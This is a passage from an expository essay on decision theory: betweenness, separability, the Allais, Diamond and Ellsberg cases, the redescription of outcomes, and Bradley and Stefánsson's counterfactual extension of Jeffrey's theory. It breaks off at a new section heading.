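If her chance of nothing rises by one percentage point, her chance of £2,000 must rise by 2.5 points to compensate. This is true everywhere in the triangle, so the lines joining lotteries she finds equally good are straight and parallel, with slope 2.5. The slope would be 1 for someone who cared only about the average prize, and it is steeper for people who are more risk-averse.

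Independence makes the indifference lines straight and parallel. If two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good, so the straight segment between them lies on a single indifference line. Mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportion keeps them equally good and moves each the same fraction of the way towards the third. This shortens the segment between them but does not change its slope.

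The four gambles that Allais put to Savage over lunch fit in the same kind of triangle:

| Gamble | P($0) | P($2,500,000) |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 11% chance of $500,000 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 10% chance of $2,500,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In both choices, taking the riskier gamble means moving 0.01 to the right and 0.10 up, a slope of 10. If all the indifference lines are steeper than 10, the safer gamble is better both times, and if they are all flatter, the riskier one is. Savage's original answers are possible only if the lines are steeper than 10 on the left of the triangle and flatter than 10 on the right. Machina calls this pattern "fanning out".

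### What betweenness keeps

The lines can fan out and still be straight. They are straight if the person satisfies **betweenness**, a weaker axiom on which a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both of them or worse than both. Suppose someone scores each of the gambles Savage faced by the formula

(1 + P($2,500,000)) ÷ (0.05 + P($0)).

The sure $500,000 scores 20 and the alternative gamble scores 18.3, so she takes the sure money. The 11% chance of $500,000 scores 1.06 and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 scores 1.16, so she switches to the riskier gamble, as Savage did. All lotteries with the same score lie on a straight line, so she satisfies betweenness. However, the lines spread out from a point outside the triangle and get flatter towards the right. She also never turns down a better chance at a larger prize.

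If the only outcomes are who gets the kidney, Diamond's preference breaks betweenness, because the hospital ranks the coin toss above both outright gifts.

Eddie Dekel showed in 1986 that, under the betweenness axiom, each indifference line is one that some expected-utility maximiser could have, but different lines may need different utility functions. Akita has since given a shorter proof in *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences*.

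*The Two Faces of Independence* identifies the other half of the independence axiom as homotheticity, which means that indifference curves are scaled copies of one another. Betweenness makes the curves straight, and straight lines that are scaled copies of one another are parallel, so the two conditions together are equivalent to independence. Many theorists have kept betweenness and given up homotheticity, but a significant share of the paper's experimental subjects satisfied homotheticity and violated betweenness. In *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, Camerer and Ho also report widespread violations of betweenness, though people violate it less systematically when they see a mixture laid out as a lottery over lotteries. Betweenness is therefore a mathematically useful weakening of independence, but it isn't clear that it describes people's preferences.

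### When someone cannot rank every option

All these theorems assume that a person can rank any two prospects. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, asks what happens if she can't. He imagines someone who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate for trading one against the other. If she could gain four apples by giving up two oranges, she would prefer neither the trade nor keeping what she has. The same is true if she could gain four oranges by giving up two apples. On average, a coin toss between these two trades would gain her one apple and one orange, which she would certainly like. But she would end up with one of the trades, and she prefers neither to what she already has.

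Lederman calls the principle behind this second thought Negative Dominance. According to this principle, you should prefer one lottery to another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. When preferences are complete, this amounts to a dominance rule that hardly anyone disputes. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when a person's preferences have enough gaps of this kind, and he constructs a consistent theory in which Negative Dominance holds but independence does not.

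Lederman's result gives a reason to doubt independence that doesn't depend on regret or fairness. But it doesn't support the hospital's preference for tossing a coin over giving the kidney to one patient outright. If the outcomes are only who gets the kidney, and the hospital is indifferent between the patients, that preference violates Negative Dominance too.

### Separability across people and states

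Harsanyi wanted to average utility across people as well as across states. His 1955 aggregation theorem assumes that society and each individual satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society ranks prospects as equally good whenever every individual does. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone maximises expected utility.

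The theorems represent a social prospect as a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each state. The number in each cell is how much that person gets in that state. If two prospects differ only in one person's row, society must rank them as that person ranks her own prospects. If they differ only in one column, society's ranking must follow a ranking of the distributions in that state. More in any cell is better, other things equal, and small changes never cause jumps in the ranking. Many alternatives to expected utility satisfy the condition on columns, which is one reason it looks harmless.

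Mongin and Pivato prove from these conditions that society's ranking follows a sum with one term for every cell in the grid. The proof needs only two people and two states. Each row overlaps with each column in a single cell, so Gorman's result implies that every cell is separable, and then that every combination of cells is too.

Tom's ranking of prospects on a coin toss satisfies the two-state version of separability, even though no sum represents it. But the theorem implies that if Tom lives in a society that meets all of Mongin and Pivato's conditions, a sum must represent his ranking too. Adding a second person thus has the same effect as adding a third state. So no society can both defer to Tom about his own prospects and judge distributions state by state as those conditions require.

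At this stage each cell can still have its own value function, so the sum isn't yet an average. To get further, Mongin and Pivato assume that society ranks distributions in the same way whichever state occurs. The trade-offs between people must then be the same in every state. If taking £100 from Ann to give Bob £150 is just worthwhile when the coin lands heads, it is also just worthwhile on tails. The value functions for tails must therefore be a fixed multiple of those for heads, and these multiples serve as probabilities:

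W = Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢⱼ),

where xᵢⱼ is what person i gets in state j, uᵢ is her utility function and pⱼ is the weight of state j. For Joan on her own, nothing tied the value of money in illness to its value in health. In a society, comparisons between people supply the common scale.

The result requires everyone, including society, to maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. As Mongin and Pivato point out, one can read this either as a characterisation of a form of utilitarianism or as a proof that the conditions are impossible to meet. They interpret Broome as treating shared probabilities as a strict condition that people can still meet, while Mongin, in earlier work with Claude d'Aspremont, leaned towards impossibility. People can agree on probabilities much more easily for a coin toss than for an election, so Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*,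 build a framework with one objective and one subjective source of uncertainty.

Some economists had hoped that weakening the sure-thing principle would make society's concern for people's prospects compatible with its concern for results. The 2015 theorem rules this out as long as society ranks distributions the same way in every state. Anyone who thinks non-separable preferences are reasonable must also give up following people's own rankings of their prospects, judging results state by state, or using the same standard in each state.

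### Three ways to save one life on average

An example shows which condition each moral concern violates. Ann and Bob are in danger, and a rescuer can choose among three plans, two of which depend on the toss of a fair coin.

| | Survivors on heads | Survivors on tails | Ann's chance | Bob's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ann and Bob | nobody | ½ | ½ |
| Y | Ann | Bob | ½ | ½ |
| Z | Ann | Ann | 1 | 0 |

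Each plan saves one person on average, so each scores 1 if we add up lives, counting Ann and Bob equally and weighting heads and tails by ½ each.

Many people would still rank them, in ways that the sum can't represent. Y seems fairer than Z because it gives Bob a chance of living. Someone who cares about equality of results may prefer X to Y, because in X Ann and Bob either both live or both die, whereas in Y one lives and the other dies. Someone else may prefer Y to X because Y guarantees a survivor.

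Plans Y and Z both save Ann on heads, but on tails Y saves Bob and Z saves Ann. If the rescuer judges results state by state and doesn't favour either person, the plans are equally good. Someone who prefers Y for its fairness must therefore deny that we can judge the result on tails without considering the result on heads. They think saving Bob on tails is better than saving Ann because Ann would have lived on heads.

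X and Y differ in the rows instead. Ann lives on heads and dies on tails in both plans. Bob lives on heads in X and on tails in Y, but the coin is fair, so he has no self-interested reason to prefer either plan. If the rescuer follows Bob's ranking when only Bob's prospect changes, X and Y are equally good. The rescuer can prefer X for its equality, or Y because somebody is sure to survive, only by caring about how Bob's outcomes correlate with Ann's, even though each of them has the same chance of surviving in both plans.

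So a person can accept one kind of separability and reject the other. A rescuer who cares only about chances ranks X and Y equally, above Z. One who cares only about how many people survive in each state ranks Y and Z equally, and may rank X above or below them. A rescuer who ranks X above Y and Y above Z for the reasons given rejects both kinds.

X and Y tie even if Ann and Bob have different weights. If saving Ann is worth a and saving Bob is worth b, X and Y both score ½(a + b). As with the kidney, Y can't score higher than both saving Ann for certain and saving Bob for certain.

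### Samuelson's argument from exclusive outcomes

The theorems show that much follows from separability, so it matters whether there is an independent reason to accept it. Nobody thinks it holds for goods in general. A left shoe, for example, is worth much more to someone who has the matching right shoe. Mongin and Pivato mention that Gorman doubted the separability assumptions he was studying. Separability over time has problems too, because consumption today can form habits that affect what people enjoy tomorrow. The sure-thing principle is mathematically the same condition applied to states, so any argument that it is more plausible for states than for goods or times has to appeal to what states are.

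Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, gave the best-known argument of this kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already remarked that the alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive, so "no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". According to Fishburn and Wakker, Savage first persuaded Samuelson to accept independence with an argument about betting, but Samuelson came to find the point about mutual exclusivity more convincing. A left shoe and a right shoe complement each other because someone can wear them together, but nobody receives both what a coin pays on heads and what it pays on tails, so the two prizes can't complement each other in this way.

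*The Early Debates* illustrates this with travel agencies. Suppose you prefer a ticket to Paris to a ticket to London, and one agency offers a chance of the Paris ticket while another offers a chance of the London ticket. Both then add the same chance of winning London theatre vouchers. If the vouchers came with the ticket, they could well make you prefer London. But if you get them instead of a ticket, you have no trip to use them on, so they give you no reason to change agencies.

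Samuelson's argument works well against this sort of complementarity, where the value comes from using two things together. It shows that separability over states is more plausible than separability over goods. It applies to the comparison of Y with Z, where the question is whether the outcome on heads can affect the value of the outcome on tails, but not to the comparison of X with Y, where the dispute is about inequality within a single outcome.

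The outcome in one state can affect the value of the outcome in another, even though you never enjoy both. Machina describes the usual defence of independence in terms of a coin. If it lands tails, your choice about heads won't have mattered, and if it lands heads, you effectively face the choice you would have faced without the coin. He replies that people's preferences about heads may well depend on what would otherwise have happened. If tails would have brought you a fortune, landing heads is already bad luck, and you may not want to take another risk. If tails would have brought you very little, you may be more willing to gamble on heads.

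To exclude this, Samuelson must also assume that what could have happened makes no difference to the value of what does happen. People with Allais's or Diamond's preferences may deny this assumption, which is called ethical actualism. Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that ethical actualism alone would not establish separability. Broome holds that Samuelson's point creates at least a presumption in favour of separability. This seems a fair estimate of its strength, since anyone who claims that the outcome on tails affects the value of the outcome on heads should be able to say how.

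In Diamond's case, the objection that the outcomes exclude each other can be answered. The hospital cares about Bob's chance of getting the kidney, and never thought the two possible transplants were useful together. Exclusivity is no objection to caring about his chance, since the hospital needs a lottery only because Ann and Bob can't both receive the single kidney. With Allais's lotteries, someone who fears regret can also answer the objection. A cautious person may say instead that she has to choose before the draw, when all the prizes are still possible, and that she is judging the whole range of them.

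## Whether describing outcomes more finely removes the conflict

The contradictions in Allais's and Diamond's cases depend on counting certain outcomes as the same. "Ann gets the kidney" has to have one utility for the hospital, whether or not anyone tossed a coin first. If we write the toss into the outcome, the hospital has four possible outcomes instead of two:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
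| Toss | Ann, after a toss | Bob, after a toss |
| Ann outright | Ann, with no toss | Ann, with no toss |
| Bob outright | Bob, with no toss | Bob, with no toss |
| Reversed toss | Bob, after a toss | Ann, after a toss |

Suppose each outcome with a toss has utility 10 and each outcome without one has utility 8. Each toss then has an expected utility of 10 and each outright gift has 8, so the hospital maximises expected utility by tossing the coin. Preferring the toss doesn't violate the sure-thing principle either. The principle applied before because the toss and the gift to Ann had the same outcome on heads, but now they have no shared outcome to replace.

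Philosophers use the term **individuation** of outcomes for the choice of which differences make two outcomes distinct. Expected utility theory needs fairly detailed outcomes anyway. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" can't have a single utility until we specify the weather.

Broome treats Allais's lotteries in the same way, by writing regret into the outcome. If your utility is proportional to money, L1 beats the certain £2,400 of L2 by £9 on average. We then count "£0, when £2,400 was certain" as a separate outcome that is worse than an ordinary £0. L1 produces it on one ticket in 100, so you will prefer L2 if the regret is as bad as losing more than £900. If L3 never produces this outcome, it still beats L4 by £9, and you have Allais's preferences without breaking any axiom.

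### The emptiness objection

The trouble with this method is that it can remove too many conflicts, including violations of transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. He also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse the mountains. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. The circle disappears if "home, having refused Rome" and "home, having refused the mountains" are different outcomes, because Maurice then ranks the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

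Filipović compares him with Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has odd feelings about each pairing. We can remove the circle in his preferences too, by distinguishing "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and we can remove any other circular preferences the same way.

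Expected utility is just as easy to satisfy. Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, explains that if we label every outcome with the option that produced it, no two options share an outcome, so we can choose the utilities for each option separately. Suppose someone wants £100 but prefers a 1% chance of it to a 99% chance. If we give both outcomes of the first gamble utility 10 and both outcomes of the second utility 9, she maximises expected utility whatever probabilities we use, so we can't infer anything about her beliefs from her choices.

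*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) traces this worry to the early debates about the Allais paradox. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky, writing about regret in 1975, said that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". The normative half of his complaint matters more here, because if no pattern of preference can violate separability, then separability can't be a reason to criticise anyone's preferences, including the hospital's.

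### Broome's rational requirements of indifference

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. He also states the condition as "rational requirements of indifference", under which a rational person must be indifferent between two outcomes that don't differ in a justifier. We can then describe outcomes in as much detail as we like, because extra detail can't affect a rational person's ranking unless it includes a justifier.

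This lets the axioms rule out some preferences again. £100 is equally good whichever gamble it comes from, so the woman who prefers the 1% chance can't give it two utilities. Herb cares only about returns, so the shares he turned down give him no reason to value Fiat differently, and his preferences are circular again. Maurice may still avoid the conflict if refusing the mountains really is cowardly and that cowardice makes staying at home worse.

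Broome accepts that his condition conflicts with the view, usually attributed to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and reason can only criticise combinations of preferences. He argues that a theory of consistency can't work on that view, because it first needs an account of which preferences between outcomes are rational.

For Diamond's case, that means asking whether it is rational to prefer that Ann get the kidney after a toss rather than without one. If it is, the hospital's preference is consistent with the sure-thing principle. If it isn't, the preference violates the principle, but only because we have already decided that the hospital shouldn't care about the toss. So a defender of separability who accepts Broome's condition can't use the sure-thing principle as an independent argument against Diamond, and has to argue directly about fairness.

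It can also be hard to tell what counts as a justifier. Broome's test is whether the difference changes how good the outcome is. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether it makes staying at home worse, but people who disagree about whether Maurice should care will disagree about that too.

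James Dreier proposes that two outcomes differ if the person actually prefers one to the other. He points out that someone may not have the unusual preference that would make sense of her choices, so he asks about preferences she could never act on. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home, with no mountains on offer", but he can imagine that staying at home wouldn't be cowardly and say which he would like more. If his redescribed ranking is transitive, he must say home. If he says mountaineering, cowardice doesn't explain his circular preferences, and they are inconsistent.

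Philip Pettit's version distinguishes outcomes by the properties a person desires or wants to avoid, such as fairness or cowardice. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this differs much from Dreier's, because the properties someone desires are her reasons for preferring one outcome to another. Herb can probably pass both tests if he is sincere about his odd feelings. Filipović takes this to show that such tests are too permissive. Someone who agrees with Hume can reply that Herb has strange desires and pursues them consistently, but then the theory gives no grounds for saying that Herb has made a mistake.

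Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks we need no constraint. Suppose rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, but someone prefers one of them and pays to get it. On Broome's account, we have to give both outcomes the same utility and say that she fails to maximise it. Schwarz finds it more natural to say that she acts sensibly on an irrational desire. He considers much of the dispute verbal. Economists have to limit what utility can depend on because they want a utility function over goods that predicts what people buy. Philosophers want an account of how to pursue any goals, so it doesn't worry him that every pattern of behaviour fits some goal. This makes expected utility theory safe from Diamond's example, but it also means that Savage can't use the theory to show that Allais's preferences are irrational.

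### Prospects that could not exist

Savage's theorem applies only to someone who ranks every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. Broome named this the **rectangular field assumption**. It causes little trouble when the outcomes are sums of money, since a lottery organiser can attach any prize to any ticket. But if "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the person must also rank a prospect that provides it when the weather is cold.

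The hospital has the same problem. One of the prospects it has to rank gives "Bob, after a fair toss" on both heads and tails, but if Bob gets the kidney however the coin lands, the toss isn't fair. With Allais's lotteries, one prospect gives "nothing, after taking a risk and forgoing a certain gain" on all 100 tickets, but somebody who is certain to get nothing hasn't taken a risk. Under the utilities we gave the hospital, "Bob, after a fair toss" on both sides of the coin scores 10 and giving Bob the kidney outright scores 8, although Bob is certain to get the kidney in both.

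We can't leave these prospects out, because the theorem uses them to measure utilities. Suppose the hospital ranks only the four prospects in the table. Its preferences fit a utility of 10 for each outcome with a toss, but they fit 15 for "Ann, after a toss" and 5 for "Bob, after a toss" equally well, since each toss still averages 10. The second assignment ranks Bob getting the kidney after a toss below Bob getting it outright, which has utility 8. The hospital doesn't have that preference, but its ranking of the four prospects doesn't rule out the second assignment.

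The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an internal tension in Savage's theory. The sure-thing principle is plausible only if outcomes include everything that matters, such as regret or a fair chance, but the more they include, the more a person has to rank prospects that are impossible.

Dreier thinks the problem is less serious than it looks, and his appeal to preferences we can't act on partly supports this. The hospital can say whether it would rather Bob had got the kidney after a toss or without one, even if nobody could offer it that choice. This is enough to reject the 15 and 5. But it is harder to see what the hospital could mean by ranking a fair toss that Bob is certain to win.

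Others have proved similar theorems from weaker assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Bradley did so in 2007 by adding structure to the set of prospects. Savage also assumed that for every outcome there is a prospect that gives it in every state. Gaifman and Liu, in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018), show that for gambles with finitely many outcomes, two such prospects are enough if the person doesn't rank them equally. These could be two fixed sums of money, so nobody has to imagine getting "Bob, after a fair toss" in every state. But a theory can drop that prospect and still contain other impossible ones, such as one that gives "Bob, after a fair toss" on heads and "Bob, with no toss" on tails.

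The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the assumption. A person ranks propositions, including propositions about what she does, and has to rank only those she thinks could be true. The value of an option is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities given that she chooses it. "Ann gets the kidney and there was a toss" can therefore have a different value from "Ann gets the kidney", and she doesn't have to rank impossible prospects. However, anyone who adopts Jeffrey's theory keeps averaging but gives up the sure-thing principle as an axiom, which is the principle redescription was supposed to protect.

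### Features of the whole prospect

In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends people who care about what she calls global properties of an option, such as its worst possible outcome. Expected utility theory leaves these properties out. Under that theory, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, a 50% chance of a million dollars adds the same amount to a gamble's expected utility whatever the other outcomes are. Buchak thinks a rational person can let how much that chance contributes to the gamble's value depend on the other outcomes.

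Someone might prefer L2 to L1 because L2 can't pay less than £2,400. If she takes L1 and draws ticket 50, she also gets £2,400, and she may be exactly as pleased with it as she would have been with £2,400 from L2, with no regret or sense of a narrow escape. She wanted a guarantee when she was choosing, and the guarantee is a feature of the whole prospect. If we describe the outcome as "£2,400, from a prospect that could have paid nothing", we attribute to her a preference between results that she doesn't have.

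Buchak also objects that this confuses means with ends. Outcomes are a person's ends, options are her means, and utility should measure only how much she values the ends. And if she cares about the minimum, the spread and all the other features of a prospect, the label on each outcome may have to describe the entire prospect. No two prospects would then share an outcome, and utilities could again represent any ranking.

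The best reply is Pettigrew's. He accepts that utility attaches to an outcome together with the option that produced it, but he restricts what those utilities can be. Each is the utility of getting the prize for certain, multiplied by a factor that depends on the probabilities in the gamble, the prize's place among the possible prizes and the person's general attitude to risk. Take a gamble with a 30% chance of a small prize, a 30% chance of a medium one and a 40% chance of a large one, and suppose that getting these prizes for certain has utility 10, 20 and 30. For one cautious person in Pettigrew's example, the factors are as follows.

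| | Probability | Utility for certain | Factor | Utility from this gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prize | 0.3 | 10 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Medium prize | 0.3 | 20 | 1.1 | 22 |
| Large prize | 0.4 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |

The average of the last column is 16.5, against 21 without the factors. Buchak's formula also gives 16.5, and the two methods agree for every prospect, so a cautious person in Buchak's sense does maximise expected utility when outcomes are described Pettigrew's way. Pettigrew also proves that the utilities aren't arbitrary, because preferences that satisfy Buchak's axioms determine a person's probabilities and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, her utilities.

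Pettigrew's answer about means and ends relies on an example from Bernard Williams. Someone may reasonably think a prisoner's death is worse if she kills him herself than if a firing squad does. She cares about the act as well as the result, and we don't accuse her of confusing means with ends. Pettigrew sees no reason why money from a risky gamble should be different in principle.

This reply works mathematically but is less convincing as an account of what the cautious person values. In the table, the large prize is worth less to her than the small one, although she surely hopes to win the large one. Pettigrew can say that she values the small prize more because the gamble also gave her a chance of something better, and the large prize less because she was lucky to get it. But the comparison between the prizes depends on where we put the zero. Subtracting 10 from every utility in the third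 column changes the last column to 0, 11 and 8, which makes the large prize worth more than the small one. The ranking of prospects stays the same because the factors average 1. So the redescribed utilities correctly represent her choices between gambles, but we can't read them as measuring how much she values each result.

Whether redescription is accurate therefore depends on what she cares about after the draw. Some people mind having been lucky, and for them the luck belongs in the outcome. Buchak's objection still applies to someone who only wanted a guarantee before the draw and doesn't mind having been lucky afterward.

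### Where redescription works

Describing an outcome in more detail is most convincing when a person would mention the extra detail without having heard of the axioms. The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest who takes the middle slice of cake when there are three, but the smallest when there are only two. Her choices look inconsistent if we describe them only by size, but each time she is politely leaving the largest slice for someone else. Similarly, the hospital can say that it wants a fair procedure, and after the toss it is still true that Bob had a chance.

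Baccelli and Mongin still think Sen's case is an incomplete success, because they want the consistency rule to require the second choice, given the first, instead of merely not forbidding it. Once we redescribe the slices, the two choices have no options in common, so the rule doesn't apply. The hospital's new table has the same weakness. Bradley and Stefánsson add that anyone who labels an outcome "fair" must also explain what makes it fair. We can't tell from the label alone, for instance, how much the hospital should value a coin that favours Ann nine times in ten.

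Allais's preferences are harder to explain by describing outcomes more finely. The regret explanation above counted getting nothing as worse in L1 than in L3. But if you choose L3 and ticket 1 comes up, you can see that L4 would have paid £2,400, so you have the same thing to regret as with L1. The two choices also offer the same grounds for regret on every other ticket. Baccelli and Mongin show that this is why theories that compare options state by state can't produce Allais's preferences. Regret can still explain them if the two lotteries in each choice have separate draws, as the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden assumed, or if you learn only that you lost and not which ticket came up.

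Disappointment does better, because it compares a prize with the other prizes in the same lottery. Suppose every pound by which a prize falls short of the lottery's average feels like losing another 50p. L1 then scores £2,394 against £2,400 for L2, and L3 scores £549 against £547 for L4, which is Allais's pattern. But the value of each prize now depends on what the other tickets pay. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that regret theories preserve the sure-thing principle but don't accommodate Allais's preferences, while disappointment theories do the opposite. A defender of redescription can count "£0, when the average was £2,409" as a separate outcome, but the principle then survives only because it no longer applies.

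Their most successful example is a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg about unknown probabilities. An urn holds one red ball and two others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow pays the same within each pair, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose we instead treat the contents of the urn as the state, and the chance of winning as the outcome:

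| Bet | Two black | One of each | Two yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the three mixtures are equally likely and the utility of a chance of winning is its square root, red scores 0.58 and black 0.46, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80. A single utility curve therefore produces both of Ellsberg's preferences. The sure-thing principle still constrains preferences here, because different bets can share an outcome, as red and black do when there is one ball of each colour. But the principle now applies to the contents of the urn, and it still conflicts with Ellsberg's preferences if it is applied to the colour of the ball.

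## Models that value actual and counterfactual outcomes together

Labelling an outcome "after a toss" records that the hospital cares about the toss, but not what about the toss matters to it. A more informative model records who got the kidney and who would have got it if the coin had landed the other way, and assigns a value to the combination. Bradley and Stefánsson do this by extending Jeffrey's decision theory. Statisticians and economists have built a similar model for medical and legal decisions, in which the counterfactual outcome is the result a different treatment would have had.

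### Jeffrey's theory

In Jeffrey's theory, a person assigns a probability and a **desirability** to every proposition she thinks could be true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true:

Des(A) = Σ Des(w) × Prob(w | A).

If a picnic is worth 10 when it's dry and 2 when it rains, and the chance of rain is one in four, then "we have a picnic" has desirability 8.

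The main axiom is called averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" is no better than the better of them and no worse than the worse. A further axiom, impartiality, makes an agent's preferences consistent with a single set of probabilities. Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 that, given some technical conditions on the set of propositions, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking fits Jeffrey's formula if and only if it satisfies both axioms.

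Separability isn't one of the axioms, and it can fail because options affect probabilities. For example, a smoker who compares smoking with quitting one lifespan at a time ignores the effect of her choice on how long she is likely to live.

This doesn't help the hospital. If the only relevant worlds are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", the desirability of the toss is an average of the desirabilities of those two worlds, so it can't be higher than both. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore need to distinguish more possibilities.

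### Adding what would have happened

They replace each world with a list ⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩. The first entry is the actual world, and each wᵢ is the world that would be actual if some supposition Sᵢ were true. In the hospital's case the suppositions are "heads" and "tails". Probabilities p and utilities u now belong to whole lists, and the desirability of a proposition α is

Des(α) = Σ u(ω) × p(ω) ÷ Prob(α),

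where the sum covers every list ω on which α is true. The lists come from Bradley's earlier work on the meaning of "if" statements. Stefánsson used them to extend Jeffrey's theory in his doctoral thesis, *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation* (2014), which also builds an ethical theory called Modal Consequentialism on the result.

Suppose an observer doesn't yet know which of four plans the hospital will follow. She thinks they are equally likely and that the plan has no effect on the coin. She gives a list utility 1 if the other patient would have got the kidney had the coin landed the other way, and −1 if the same patient would have got it. (Bradley and Stefánsson choose the zero so that the average over all lists is 0, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

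| Plan | On heads | On tails | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss | Ann | Bob | 1 |
| Reversed toss | Bob | Ann | 1 |
| Ann outright | Ann | Ann | −1 |
| Bob outright | Bob | Bob | −1 |

Like Diamond, she prefers the toss to both outright gifts, and she still satisfies the averaging axiom. "Ann gets the kidney" has desirability 0 because Ann is equally likely to get it through a toss or an outright gift.

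The model can also represent a coin that gives Ann the kidney nine times in ten. We replace the coin with ten equally likely tickets. The list then shows that Bob would have got the kidney on only one ticket, and the utility can depend on that number.

Allais's preferences fit the same pattern. Winning nothing after taking a risk is worse if the other option guaranteed a prize. This applies to L1, because L2 guaranteed a prize, but not to L3, even if the same ticket decides both L3 and L4 and L4 would have paid £2,400 on it. The person must then mind having given up a guarantee, not merely having missed the money.

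However, the emptiness objection applies again if we can assign utilities this freely. If each list specifies what happens in every state, two different prospects never share a list, so we can again choose the utilities for each prospect separately. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the theory isn't trivial, because a person's preferences between all propositions have to satisfy the axioms. Given her attitudes to the four plans, the axioms do limit her attitude to "Ann gets the kidney", but they allow every ranking of the plans themselves.

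### What expected utility adds

Bradley and Stefánsson then ask what else a person must accept for her desirabilities to be expected utilities. Let ⟨Y₁, …, Yₙ⟩ be a prospect that yields Yᵢ if Sᵢ is true. Its desirability is an expected utility if

Des(⟨Y₁, …, Yₙ⟩) = Σ Des(Yᵢ | Sᵢ) × Prob(Sᵢ)

however we divide the possibilities into suppositions. Here Des(Y | S) means Des(Y and S) − Des(S). Five conditions matter. In the table, X is any proposition that can't be true together with Sᵢ.

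| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfact separability | Des(⟨Y₁, …, Yₙ⟩) = Des(Y₁) + … + Des(Yₙ) | What would happen on heads adds the same value whatever would happen on tails. |
| Prospect actualism | Des(X, Yᵢ) = Des(X) | Given any fact incompatible with tails, it doesn't matter what would have happened on tails. |
| Restricted actualism | Des(not Sᵢ, Yᵢ) = Des(not Sᵢ) | Given only that the coin didn't land tails, it doesn't matter what would have happened on tails. |
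| Fact–counterfact independence | Prob(X, Yᵢ) = Prob(X) × Prob(Yᵢ) | What happened on heads is no evidence about what would have happened on tails. |
| Supposition independence | Prob(Sᵢ, Yᵢ) = Prob(Sᵢ) × Prob(Yᵢ) | Whether the coin lands tails is no evidence about what would happen if it did. |

The result also assumes **centring**, which means that if a supposition is in fact true, the world that would be actual under it is the actual world. Given centring, these three statements are equivalent:

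- The person's desirabilities are expected utilities.
- She satisfies prospect actualism and fact–counterfact independence.
- She satisfies counterfact separability, restricted actualism and supposition independence.

For the observer, "Ann would get the kidney on heads" has desirability 0, and so does "Bob would get it on tails", but together they have desirability 1, which violates counterfact separability. "Heads, and Ann gets it" also has desirability 0, which rises to 1 if we add that Bob would have got it on tails, so prospect actualism fails too. The other three conditions hold. For example, if she learns only that the coin landed heads and that Bob would have got the kidney on tails, there is an even chance that Bob got it on heads as well, and the desirability stays at 0. Only her values conflict with expected utility theory, since her beliefs meet its requirements.

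Prospect actualism and restricted actualism are formal versions of ethical actualism, the idea that only what actually happens matters. Samuelson relied on this idea to defend separability, but Bradley and Stefánsson show that the two aren't the same. For example, an observer might award one point for each side of the coin on which Bob would get the kidney, including the side that doesn't come up. She satisfies counterfact separability because her points add up. But after the coin lands heads, she still thinks it better if Bob would have got the kidney on tails, so she rejects ethical actualism.

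They weaken ethical actualism further to world actualism, u(⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩) = u(w). Broome's redescriptions can guarantee this condition by including any regret or unfairness in the description of the actual world. World actualism implies prospect actualism only if fact–counterfact independence also holds, so redescription alone doesn't produce expected utility.

### The two boxes

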